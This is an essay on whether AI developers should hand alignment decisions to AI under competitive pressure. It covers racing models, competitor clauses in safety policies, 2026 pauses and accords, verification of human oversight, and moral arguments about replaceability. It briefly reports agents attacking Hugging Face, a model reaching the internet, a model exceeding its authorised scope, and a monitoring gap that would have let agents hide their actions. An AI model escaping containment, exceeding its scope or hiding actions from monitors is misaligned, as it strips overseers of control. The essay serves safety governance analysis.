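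These results are about different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues study what happens when teams know each other's skill, in a race where each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. Fudenberg and Koh study a race in which a firm can learn that its rival has stopped and stop in return. A developer that wants to avoid hurrying its rivals should therefore be more careful about advertising how capable its AI is than about proving that people still check its judgments. Even such proof has a drawback in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because if each firm can quickly see whether the other has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

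A handoff is particularly hard to observe, since it can happen inside a company months before customers notice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second model by the same two economists, includes a delay between building a capability and revealing it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for both to keep to a slow pace. Secrecy might avoid alarming rivals, but if companies can hide handoffs, each has to worry that the others have already made one.

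Safety improvements also have mixed effects. In the draft by Stafford and colleagues, making the riskiest version of a technology safer can increase the overall danger, because states become willing to use it. In one of their examples, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if a single attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, in the safest equilibrium, both hold back until the follower catches up, and even then they choose a less powerful version. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to deploy the most powerful version they can.

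Gan finds a milder version of this effect. In his model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept their original speed. But racing companies respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%. This cancels about a quarter of the gain, so the risk falls only to 66%. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety progress makes a slow pace easier to sustain, although even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

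A developer that plans to hand alignment decisions to AI and then share better alignment methods should ask whether its rival is putting off deferring to AI because it lacks those methods. If so, sharing them removes the rival's reason to wait, and they have to be good enough to make up for the risk of it deferring sooner.

### The argument from rivals as company policy

Some developers have written a form of the argument into their safety policies as a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard or skip a pause because of what its competitors do.

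Anthropic made the most prominent change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in version 3.0. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Recent leads have been so short that Anthropic might seldom have a significant one.

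The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic says that in its earlier policy it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It says society should care instead about "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others moved forward without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

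The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, says that the company's adoption of its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, because some measures protect society only if every relevant developer uses them.

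These clauses concern safeguards in general, but the same reasoning would apply to a rule that people must check an AI's safety judgments. A company that wanted to hand alignment decisions to AI under pressure would therefore find much of its justification already published.

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable. He credits the company with honesty and thinks it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it silently. But competitors can't rely much on a promise that holds only while the company finds its own reasons persuasive. In a stag hunt that is a loss, because a rival who would wait if Anthropic did has less reason to expect Anthropic to wait.

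Another critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disputes whether the problem was new and quotes an earlier text about commitments to delay development if safeguards were not ready. The commenter thinks it would be odd to read those commitments as lapsing whenever other developers failed to delay. The same text had warned that responsible developers might keep their commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. So people had foreseen the problem before the policy changed, and competitors' speed in 2026 can't fully explain the change unless competitors moved faster than expected.

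Anthropic is right in its main claim that the total risk is what matters, but a lone pause wouldn't necessarily raise that total. In Gan's three-company race, the total risk falls from 75% to 57% if one company slows almost to a stop. Most of the fall comes from removing that company's own danger, but about four of the 18 percentage points come from its rivals, which cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%.

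However, Gan's model holds every company's safety effort fixed, so it does not account for Anthropic's claim that a pause would sacrifice safety research that others can use. The dispute depends on how much of this research a company could do without building the most capable models. An assessment of total risk also has to include how Anthropic's clause affects everyone else's decisions.

### Three companies whose clauses trigger one another

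Imagine three developers, A, B and C, that all require people to check their AI's judgments about safety. Each policy has an exception:

- A may drop the requirement if it thinks a rival is more likely than not to hand off within six months.
- B may drop it if any rival has handed off.
- C may drop it if both rivals have handed off.

Suppose developer A hears in January that developer C is hiring for an automated research project. A puts the chance that C will hand alignment decisions to AI by July at 60%, so A hands off first. Developer B follows in March and C in May. If each handoff carries an independent 20% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk is about 49%.

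A's forecast was correct, but C handed off only because A and B had. Without A's decision, all three would still have human checks in July. All three companies followed their policies, and each can truthfully cite a rival's behaviour, so an investigator who looked at each decision separately would find nothing wrong.

The trouble starts because A's clause lets it act on a prediction. If A could relax its checks only after confirming that a rival had already handed off, nobody in this example would move. But under that rule, A would lose several months if C were about to hand off. Conditions like OpenAI's would also have stopped A in January, when C had released nothing and the danger had not yet changed. If A had been able to meet them, though, B would have learned immediately from A's public announcement that B's own exception applied.

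A promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards can fall, but the least careful developer sets that limit. If C lets people review only 5% of its AI's safety judgments, A can keep the promise by reviewing 6%. To avoid this, A could set a minimum standard that it will keep whatever others do. It could also require its staff to estimate, before they use the exception, which other companies' exceptions doing so would trigger.

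### If rivals are already going as fast as they can

The reply about racing fails if nothing the careful developer does can make its rivals hurry. A company limited by its supply of chips cannot train models faster, even if it fears a competitor. In Gan's model, for example, when there are four or five companies instead of three, each already puts 95% of its computing power into research, the most the model allows, so more pressure has no effect.

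The number of rivals also affects whether they match a small change in a company's speed. In Gan's model, a single rival matches the change however small the commercial prize is. Two rivals match it only if the prize is more than three times the value each company keeps without winning it, and three rivals only if the prize is more than eight times that value. Below these levels, rivals respond to a small acceleration by slowing slightly. A careful developer therefore shouldn't assume that rivals will match every change it makes, especially when it has many of them.

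Some rivals may also hand off for reasons unrelated to the careful developer. One that doesn't expect AI to scheme will hand off as soon as its AI does the work well enough. Another may hand off gradually, through small changes that nobody compares with what competitors are doing. And if, as Karnofsky believes, many developers would race even without competition, the careful developer's handoff adds little to their motives.

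But training models as fast as possible is different from handing off alignment decisions as fast as possible. A company can use every chip it owns and still have people approve its AI's safety judgments. A rival's handoff could then lead it to drop those approvals the next day. Anthropic, whose agents spend most of their session time waiting for people, could go considerably faster by checking less. As long as companies could speed up this much, the claim that they are already at full speed is doubtful when applied to handoffs.

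To judge whether its own handoff would hurry a rival's, a developer can most usefully find out what is holding the rival back. If the rival's AI isn't good enough yet, or it has too few chips to run many copies, outside pressure will make little difference. But if the AI is ready and the rival's staff are insisting on checks, a handoff elsewhere could persuade the rival to hand off without them. People who recently left the rival, or evaluators who work with both companies, may know which is the case.

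The rival's past behaviour is also evidence of how it would respond. The developer could list its own major releases and pauses, then check whether the rival moved a launch date, shortened its testing or changed its safety policy in the following weeks. It should compare these changes with the rival's earlier plans, since two companies that buy the same new chips will often speed up together without either reacting to the other. Slowdowns are more informative than launches. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, and a rival that used that time to extend its own tests is probably in something like a stag hunt. A rival that carried on exactly as planned may already have been moving as fast as it could, or may not have believed the pause would last.

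Written policies also give clues to how a rival would react, because a rival with a competitor clause has stated in advance what would change its mind. If the clause refers to other companies' safeguards, the careful developer's handoff could trigger it. A rival without such a clause may still react, but its directors would have to defend the change on other grounds.

If this evidence is missing or mixed, the developer can calculate the total risk twice, once with the rival's date fixed and once with it a few months earlier. In the worked example, deferring lowers the total risk if the rival's date stays fixed but raises it if the date moves earlier. A developer in that position can't use its rivals to justify a handoff until it has a good estimate of how they would respond.

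## What a refusal can change through example, agreement and shared research

If one company's handoff can push its rivals to move faster, a refusal might slow them down or make their own handoffs safer. The effect depends on what the developer does instead. It could slow down for safety work while it is still ahead, continue slowly even after rivals overtake it, or promise to hold back if others do too. In each case it can keep selling products and using a lot of AI labour under human checks.

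### Burning a lead

A developer that is far enough ahead can slow down and use the time to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Slowing down this way doesn't require anyone else's cooperation, but it can last only until rivals catch up. If every company races to build a lead that it can burn later, the leads will be short.

The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap would normally have a company spend its lead on safety research when its AI first has the minimum ability for a handoff, because earlier AI gives less help with that research. Suppose a company is three months ahead at that stage and reserves one month for its AI to use after the handoff. If supervised AI makes safety research ten times faster, the other two months are worth 20 months of work by a human team. That is enough time for a serious round of tests, but not for solving a problem that would take people decades.

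The roadmap points out that when a follower's progress comes mostly from leaked models and methods, the leader can slow down early and lose almost none of its lead, because the follower can't steal a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a rival stays two months behind by copying whatever the leader builds. If the leader trains its next model six weeks late, the rival's next model could be up to six weeks late as well. A company that complains of theft therefore has reason to think its refusal might make a difference.

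### Dropping out and giving the research away

Dropping out means slowing or stopping even though rivals will overtake the company. Carlsmith's reasons for dropping out include easing the pressure on others to race and acting as one hopes everyone in the same position would act. A company that drops out can still publish safety research and could put more of its resources into it. The companies left in the race remain as dangerous as before, except where they use that research.

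The roadmap calls a drastic version of this "self-immolation". The leading developer stops making its AI more capable, lets its rivals overtake it, and puts all its resources into alignment and preparing for a handoff. It might then give the results to whoever ends up handing off. Giving up first place would also signal that the company believes its own warnings, since it would hardly make such a sacrifice otherwise. Governments and competitors might take such a company more seriously than one that warns of danger but stays in the lead.

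Against this, the roadmap says it is plausible that rivals would fail to apply the exported methods, but calls this "a potentially self serving argument that one should be cautious about making". Executives of a leading company would like to hear that staying in the lead is the responsible choice. The roadmap expects them to push so hard to stay there that self-immolation is unlikely to be politically feasible inside a company. It also makes a moral comparison with conscientious objectors, which doesn't establish the option's practical value. The roadmap describes itself as a very rough draft, so these are considerations to investigate rather than findings.

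The practical value of shared research depends mostly on how likely rivals are to adopt it. In the worked example, refusing carried a 45% risk of catastrophe, and deferring carried a 38% risk with *k* at 0.5. If the developer instead drops out, and the rival has a 30% chance of adopting methods that cut its own chance of catastrophe from 50% to 25%, the total risk is about 38%, the same as deferring. If the chance of adoption is only 10%, the total risk is about 43%.

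The doubt about adoption also counts against a handoff meant to produce alignment methods for rivals. A rival that won't apply methods people have checked is even less likely to apply methods nobody could check. Executives who lower their estimate of what dropping out would achieve should therefore lower *k* too, unless they can explain why their AI's methods would be cheaper or easier to use.

Before deciding whether to hand alignment decisions to AI, a developer can also test whether rivals would adopt its safety methods. It could offer a rival one finished method, along with staff to help install it, and record how long adoption takes and which parts the rival leaves out.

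### Promising to hold back if others do

A company that fears being the only one to wait can promise to keep people in charge of safety judgments as long as its rivals do. In a stag hunt, this promise removes the company's worst outcome, which is waiting while its rival hands those judgments to AI.

The condition has to be one that rivals might meet. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. The blogger called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would never slow down. Suppose five rivals each have an 80% chance of agreeing, independently. The chance that all five agree is only about 33%, but the chance that the two closest rivals agree is 64%. If a promise depends on everyone, the least careful company can block it, even if its models are too far behind to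 matter yet.

If each company waits for proof that the others are holding back, they can all sincerely promise restraint and still never start. They could avoid this by setting a date for all the promises to take effect, provided enough companies have signed by then.

### What companies did in 2026

The events of 2026 give some evidence on whether restraint spreads by example. A delayed model is stronger evidence of restraint than a promise, because the delay requires an immediate sacrifice. Companies that slow down after the same scare may be reacting to the scare rather than to each other. The table sorts the main steps by whether they were promises or actions and whether another company's example influenced them.

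| 2026 | Step | Promise or costly act | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' letter on pacing AI | Request to a government | Shared worry about automated AI research |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | Costly act | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators and OpenAI promises to match it | Promise, with a modest cost if kept | Imitation by OpenAI |
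| 15 September | Meta's chief executive cites a delay to its Muse model | Costly act | Meta's own safety and security concerns |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training again | Costly act | A research model reached the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Costly act | Its own test results |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary promise | Joint political agreement |
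| October and November | Anthropic discloses a training delay | Costly act of uncertain size | A higher safety standard, by its own account |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter committed no company to anything, but one signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said it would help establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. In a stag hunt, such knowledge could help keep willing companies from racing.

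OpenAI's pauses were a real sacrifice, but its own incidents are enough to explain them, without the influence of any rival's example. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company extended its monitoring of its most capable models. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports OpenAI's estimate that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

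The September pause followed a configuration error that let a research model reach the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and repaired the weaknesses they found. Soon afterwards, Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those test results would have given OpenAI the same reason to stop if it had no competitors.

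The best case of imitation began with Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and seeking coordination with China. Anthropic committed on its own to embedding evaluators. Almost at once, Sam Altman, chief executive of its direct rival OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match that commitment. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry, and that Anthropic has begun working with its evaluators.

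Working with evaluators takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but a company can do it without falling behind its rivals. Slowing down met more resistance. Meta made a sacrifice by delaying one of its own models, but it declined to make a general promise, and Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI the day he signed the accord with the six companies. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, and nobody can enforce it in court.

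On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. If these accounts are right, Anthropic gave up progress on its next model without an accident forcing it to.

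Outsiders can't confirm the original date or tell when the work is good enough to resume. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock-market listing. The blogger believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. If investors don't regard a delay as costly, it may not impress rivals either.

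The delay may also have slowed the technology very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to produce a median estimate that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two to three days later, because research continued during the six weeks. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Under Anthropic's other new measure, which got less attention, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks.

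Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Despite the timing, OpenAI may not have been imitating Amodei, since Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had already presented the idea on 22 November. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay, but it promised to publish commercially sensitive figures on its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

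Google has shown little sign of slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, lists four new Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google had probably trained most of them before Anthropic's delay became public, so these releases can't show how it will respond. Its training decisions in early 2027 will be better evidence.

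Procedures such as embedding evaluators have spread more easily than delays. There is no public evidence that any company postponed a model in 2026 because a rival had. A developer considering a refusal could reasonably hope that rivals will copy a check that requires little of them, but it needs further reason to expect them to accept a delay.

### Three older cases of going first

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. His decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly enlarged its own programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russia did not admit the programme until 1992. The convention did not require routine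 inspections, and some Soviet officials reportedly believed that the Americans were cheating too.

The nuclear initiatives of 1991 went better. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical ones off its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty. Neither could inspect the other's cuts, and American officials later said that Russia had not completed its share.

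In April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites and left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution calling for the same restraint, and more than 30 countries had made the pledge by the end of 2023. Russia, China and India, the only other countries to have conducted such tests, did not join.

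Reciprocation came fastest in 1991, when the Soviet Union was falling apart and its leaders, like Bush, feared losing control of scattered warheads. Bush had also asked for specific steps that Gorbachev could copy within days. In 2022, it helped that many countries can detect an exploding satellite, but the states most interested in testing anti-satellite weapons still did not join. Biological weapons were easy to hide in laboratories that looked civilian, and nobody had the right to inspect those laboratories.

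A handoff resembles the biological weapons case because it is easy to hide. It would be more like 1991 if rivals feared their own AI, and the incidents of 2026 have given several of them reasons to. Comparing a handoff to either case is still probably too hopeful, because each time the United States gave up something it thought it could do without, and few AI companies would say that about their fastest way of doing research.

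### Whether restraint hands influence to the least careful

Critics of unilateral restraint reply that a company which falls behind loses staff, customers and access to government to competitors who care less about safety. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its pledge to pause. Amodei's second essay describes how he thinks a leading company influences others. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works better for a company in the lead.

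He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and adds in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticised Anthropic's revised safety policy, takes up the first point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that when a company sets an example while racing to superintelligence, others copy the racing as well as the example. If the company's own safety standards are far too low, as he believes, the example does too little good to make up for the extra racing.

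A commenter under StanislavKrym's post argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and about a 60% chance when anyone else does. This assumes a race with a single winner. If Anthropic and a rival both go ahead and their failures are independent, the chance that neither fails is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, which is lower than the 60% if Anthropic stays out.

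The objection also treats influence as something to keep, when it is useful only if a company is willing at some point to do what its rivals would not. A company that always finds its lead too valuable to risk will never use it for safety. Choosing whether to hand alignment decisions to AI is as good a chance to use that lead as the company is likely to get.

The objection is much stronger against dropping out for good than against refusing a handoff. A company that refuses can keep its products, its researchers and its seat at government meetings for a while. But its position may weaken quickly once a rival has handed off. If the rival's research goes twice as fast as the careful developer's, the rival closes a three-month lead in three months. The careful developer should therefore use its influence early, while it can still demonstrate the danger on the most capable models and offer rivals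 something they want.

Lifland proposes another way to limit the loss. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. One company can't carry out a national strategy like this, but it could copy the structure by setting a date to review its refusal and saying what it hopes to obtain by then.

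### What rivals would have to be able to check

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. OpenAI also says its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Verification would answer part of the objection about influence, because a company that can see its rivals keeping their human checks needn't fear that it is the only one doing so.

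Evaluators have to detect a breach before the company responsible can benefit from it. If they report once a month, a company that secretly hands alignment decisions to AI gains at most about a month before the others learn of it. A developer could accept that risk with a two-month lead, but probably not with a two-week lead. A conditional promise should therefore state what each company must do and how often it must prove that it is complying.

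The measures companies have proposed so far were designed to track other things. Perplexity concerns how capable a model is, not who decides whether to trust it. Diario TI also notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and that OpenAI's proposal doesn't name a verifier or a penalty.

Counting chips has a similar limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how auditors in data centres and chip factories could let the United States and China each be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were in sites it could inspect. These inspections could reveal a forbidden training run, but not whether the people who approved a permitted run understood what they were approving.

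Anthropic's 14-day waiting period comes closer, since it restricts what a new model may do inside the company. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule slows the use of AI to build more capable AI, but it exempts alignment, security and safety work, so it leaves open who makes the alignment decisions. A company could obey it fully and still let a new model judge, on its first day, whether the company's alignment methods are sound.

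To verify that a rival has not handed off, evaluators would need to establish:

- which decisions about training, trusting and releasing models require a person's approval, and whether the AI's permissions actually prevent it from going ahead without one;
- whether the people who approve can explain a random sample of recent decisions without the AI's help, and how often they reject recommendations into which evaluators have put serious errors;
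- whether staff can still stop the AI and restore an earlier version, which an unannounced drill would test;
- whether the company runs another project that the evaluators can't see, for which records of chips and electricity would be useful.

Embedded evaluators are better placed to do this than anyone outside, and they need to tell rivals only whether the company passed. They would also have to return after any failure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. A rival deciding whether to keep its own promise would want the evaluators to go back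 and check them.

An agreement among competitors to slow down might also count as a cartel, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, which says that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on reducing this risk. A law that required every developer to keep human checks would avoid the risk and also bind companies that refuse to promise anything. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules of this kind than international ones, because no existing body could enforce international rules on every state.

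Before any pact or law exists, a careful developer can admit evaluators, let them publish whether people still make its alignment decisions, and announce which evidence from which rivals would keep it from handing those decisions to AI. If no rival responds within a few months, the developer will at least be better able to predict what its rivals will do.

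## Whether the certainty of a replacement excuses the act

Suppose the careful developer has offered to keep people in charge of its alignment decisions and no rival has responded. Its rivals will hand their own alignment decisions to AI whatever it does. The developer may say that its handoff is excusable because someone else would have done the same. This is an appeal to replaceability, the claim that if one agent refuses to do something, another will do it instead. Philosophers were debating this decades ago, mostly using weapons scientists as their example.

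### George and the job that someone else will take

The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*. George is a chemist in poor health who can't find work, and the strain is harming his small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal.

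Utilitarians judge an act by how much it adds to everyone's welfare, and Williams says that on their view George should obviously take the job. He thinks that answer is wrong and traces it to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do. If that idea is right, another man's zeal for weapons can oblige George to make them. Williams finds it absurd to ask someone to set aside a conviction he has built his life around whenever other people's plans change which act would add most to welfare. He calls this demand an attack on George's integrity, because it separates what George does from what he believes in.

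A company doesn't build a life around its convictions, so the point about integrity applies more naturally to the researchers who would have to carry out a handoff. A more important difference between George's case and a handoff is that the laboratory has only one vacancy, so George keeps the zealous chemist out by taking the job. A careful developer that hands off alignment decisions to AI does not prevent its rival from doing the same.

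Williams contrasts George with Jim, a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier, Pedro, will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks the utilitarian answer, that Jim should shoot, is probably right, though not obviously so. But he insists that Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot anyone. If the captain responded to a refusal by saying that Jim had left him with no alternative, he "would have been lying, like most who use that phrase". The same applies to a developer that says its rivals leave it no choice. Their decision to hand alignment decisions to AI may give it a reason to do the same, but doesn't force it to.

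### What Glover allows and what he doesn't

Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist side in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He distinguished the excuse that an act makes very little difference from the excuse that it makes none.

Glover rejects most uses of the first excuse with a story about a hundred bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers still go hungry. He concludes that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each has caused a hundredth of it. By the same reasoning, when a company drifts into a handoff, a manager who removes one of a hundred human checks can't claim that this has no effect just because nobody would notice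 it.

The second excuse is harder to answer for anyone who judges acts by their results. Glover looks for side effects that the weapons scientist has overlooked:

- A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, while the person who takes the job might not have done anything useful with their freedom.
- Refusing on principle may make such work less respectable among colleagues, and the scientist can then campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.
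- Someone who takes the job planning to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and may find the dishonesty hard to confine to office hours.
- Some effects feed on themselves, as when each person who abandons a currency gives the next a reason to do so. Glover calls these spirals.

Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects may have little influence on anyone, but Glover says a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell, then among the world's most famous philosophers, could matter a great deal. Williams likewise sets aside the influence of George's example on others, because George isn't a public enough figure. A leading AI company is much more like Russell than like George, so strong evidence is needed to suppose that its refusal changes nothing.

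If the evidence exists, Glover accepts the excuse. He prefers this to adopting a list of absolute prohibitions or what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world but not through him. Glover thinks this principle can lead people to avoid doing wrong themselves even when others suffer as a result. He also objects that it relies on a disputed moral difference between doing harm and knowingly letting it happen.

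His last conclusion is that people who rightly accept the excuse should sometimes not say so in print. If everyone learned that it can be valid, many would use it when it isn't. If an AI developer says publicly that it is justified in handing alignment decisions to AI because rivals will certainly do so anyway, it gives less careful companies the same excuse. But if it keeps this reasoning secret, outsiders can't check it.

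Kagan (2011) describes a related puzzle for consequentialists, in which many people together cause a bad result even though no individual's act seems to change it. A single handoff is different because one scheming AI in charge of a leading laboratory could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Following the policy one would want everyone to follow

A company that accepts all this may still refuse. Carlsmith suggests that it might find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway. He separately lists the aim of following the policy one hopes everyone in one's position would follow, whether or not they will.

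Such a policy is appealing partly for moral reasons, since it seems wrong to make an exception for oneself. There is also an argument from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. If several companies reason in much the same way, each one's conclusion is good evidence of what the others will conclude, so perhaps each should choose as though it were choosing for all of them.

Suppose there are five developers, each handoff carries an independent 20% risk of catastrophe, and no developer can protect the world from the others. If all five hand off, the total risk is about 67%. A single refusal lowers it to 59%. If three of them reason alike and all refuse, the risk falls to 36% even though the other two go ahead. Each of the three could therefore conclude that refusing lowers the risk by eight percentage points if it thinks of itself as choosing alone, or by 31 if it thinks of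 the three as choosing together.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains why this reasoning doesn't persuade him that Anthropic should shut down on its own. Some companies in the race say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does. They don't decide the way a careful company does, so the careful company can't treat its choice as a choice for them too. He notes that some decision theories might recommend the policy these companies would adopt if they had better views, but he finds that less natural.

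This limits the policy argument but doesn't defeat it. In the example, the three careful companies can still lower the risk by 31 points despite the two reckless ones. The answer would change if a careful company's AI could make the reckless companies safe, because if all three careful companies refused, they would also give up that protection.

A developer that asks "what if everyone did that?" also has to decide which facts about its situation to include in the description of its act. Glover reports an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that this question gives the same answer as asking about one person's act, once the description includes everything that affects the results. It would be terrible if every developer handed alignment decisions to AI, but it might be fine if every careful developer with a reckless rival did so whenever this lowered the total risk. Critics of Lyons would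 leave some facts about other people out of the description. Glover replies that this can be disastrous, as when a country in a nuclear standoff disarms alone because it would be good if all countries did.

He is right that a developer shouldn't ignore what its rivals will do, but it should also consider how they would apply the policy it has in mind. In practice, "the careful developer should defer" will become "defer if you think you are the careful developer". If all five companies in the example think so, all five hand off and the risk is 67%.

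Fairness might be another reason to refuse, but only in some cases. If other companies keep their human checks and one drops them, that company benefits from their restraint and exposes them to more danger. Glover accepts complaints of this kind, as when one man stops pushing a car and the others have to push harder, but not when nobody else is worse off. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, replies that people who care about fairness may think it wrong not to do one's share even when nobody else is worse off as a result. If the rivals have already dropped their checks, though, the careful developer has little shared restraint left to exploit.

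### The comparison with conscientious objectors

The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap says it is quite plausible that people will later see a leading company's self-immolation, in which it gives up its lead to work on safety, as the obviously moral choice. It suggests they may see it this way although the practical effects don't seem to justify that judgment. The roadmap compares such a company to people who refused to take part in the Holocaust, who were obviously right to refuse even though the Nazis would have replaced them with less scrupulous people.

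The certainty of a replacement does little on its own to excuse an act. Few people would forgive a death-camp guard because another guard was available, even if that was true. Glover makes the same point about hired killers and torturers, whose jobs someone else will always take.

But the guard's work was murder, and it protected nobody. A handoff might prevent a catastrophe, and the developer hopes that it will. A closer comparison would be someone who took a post in the camp to smuggle prisoners out. Most people would judge him by how likely his plan was to work and what he had to do in the meantime.

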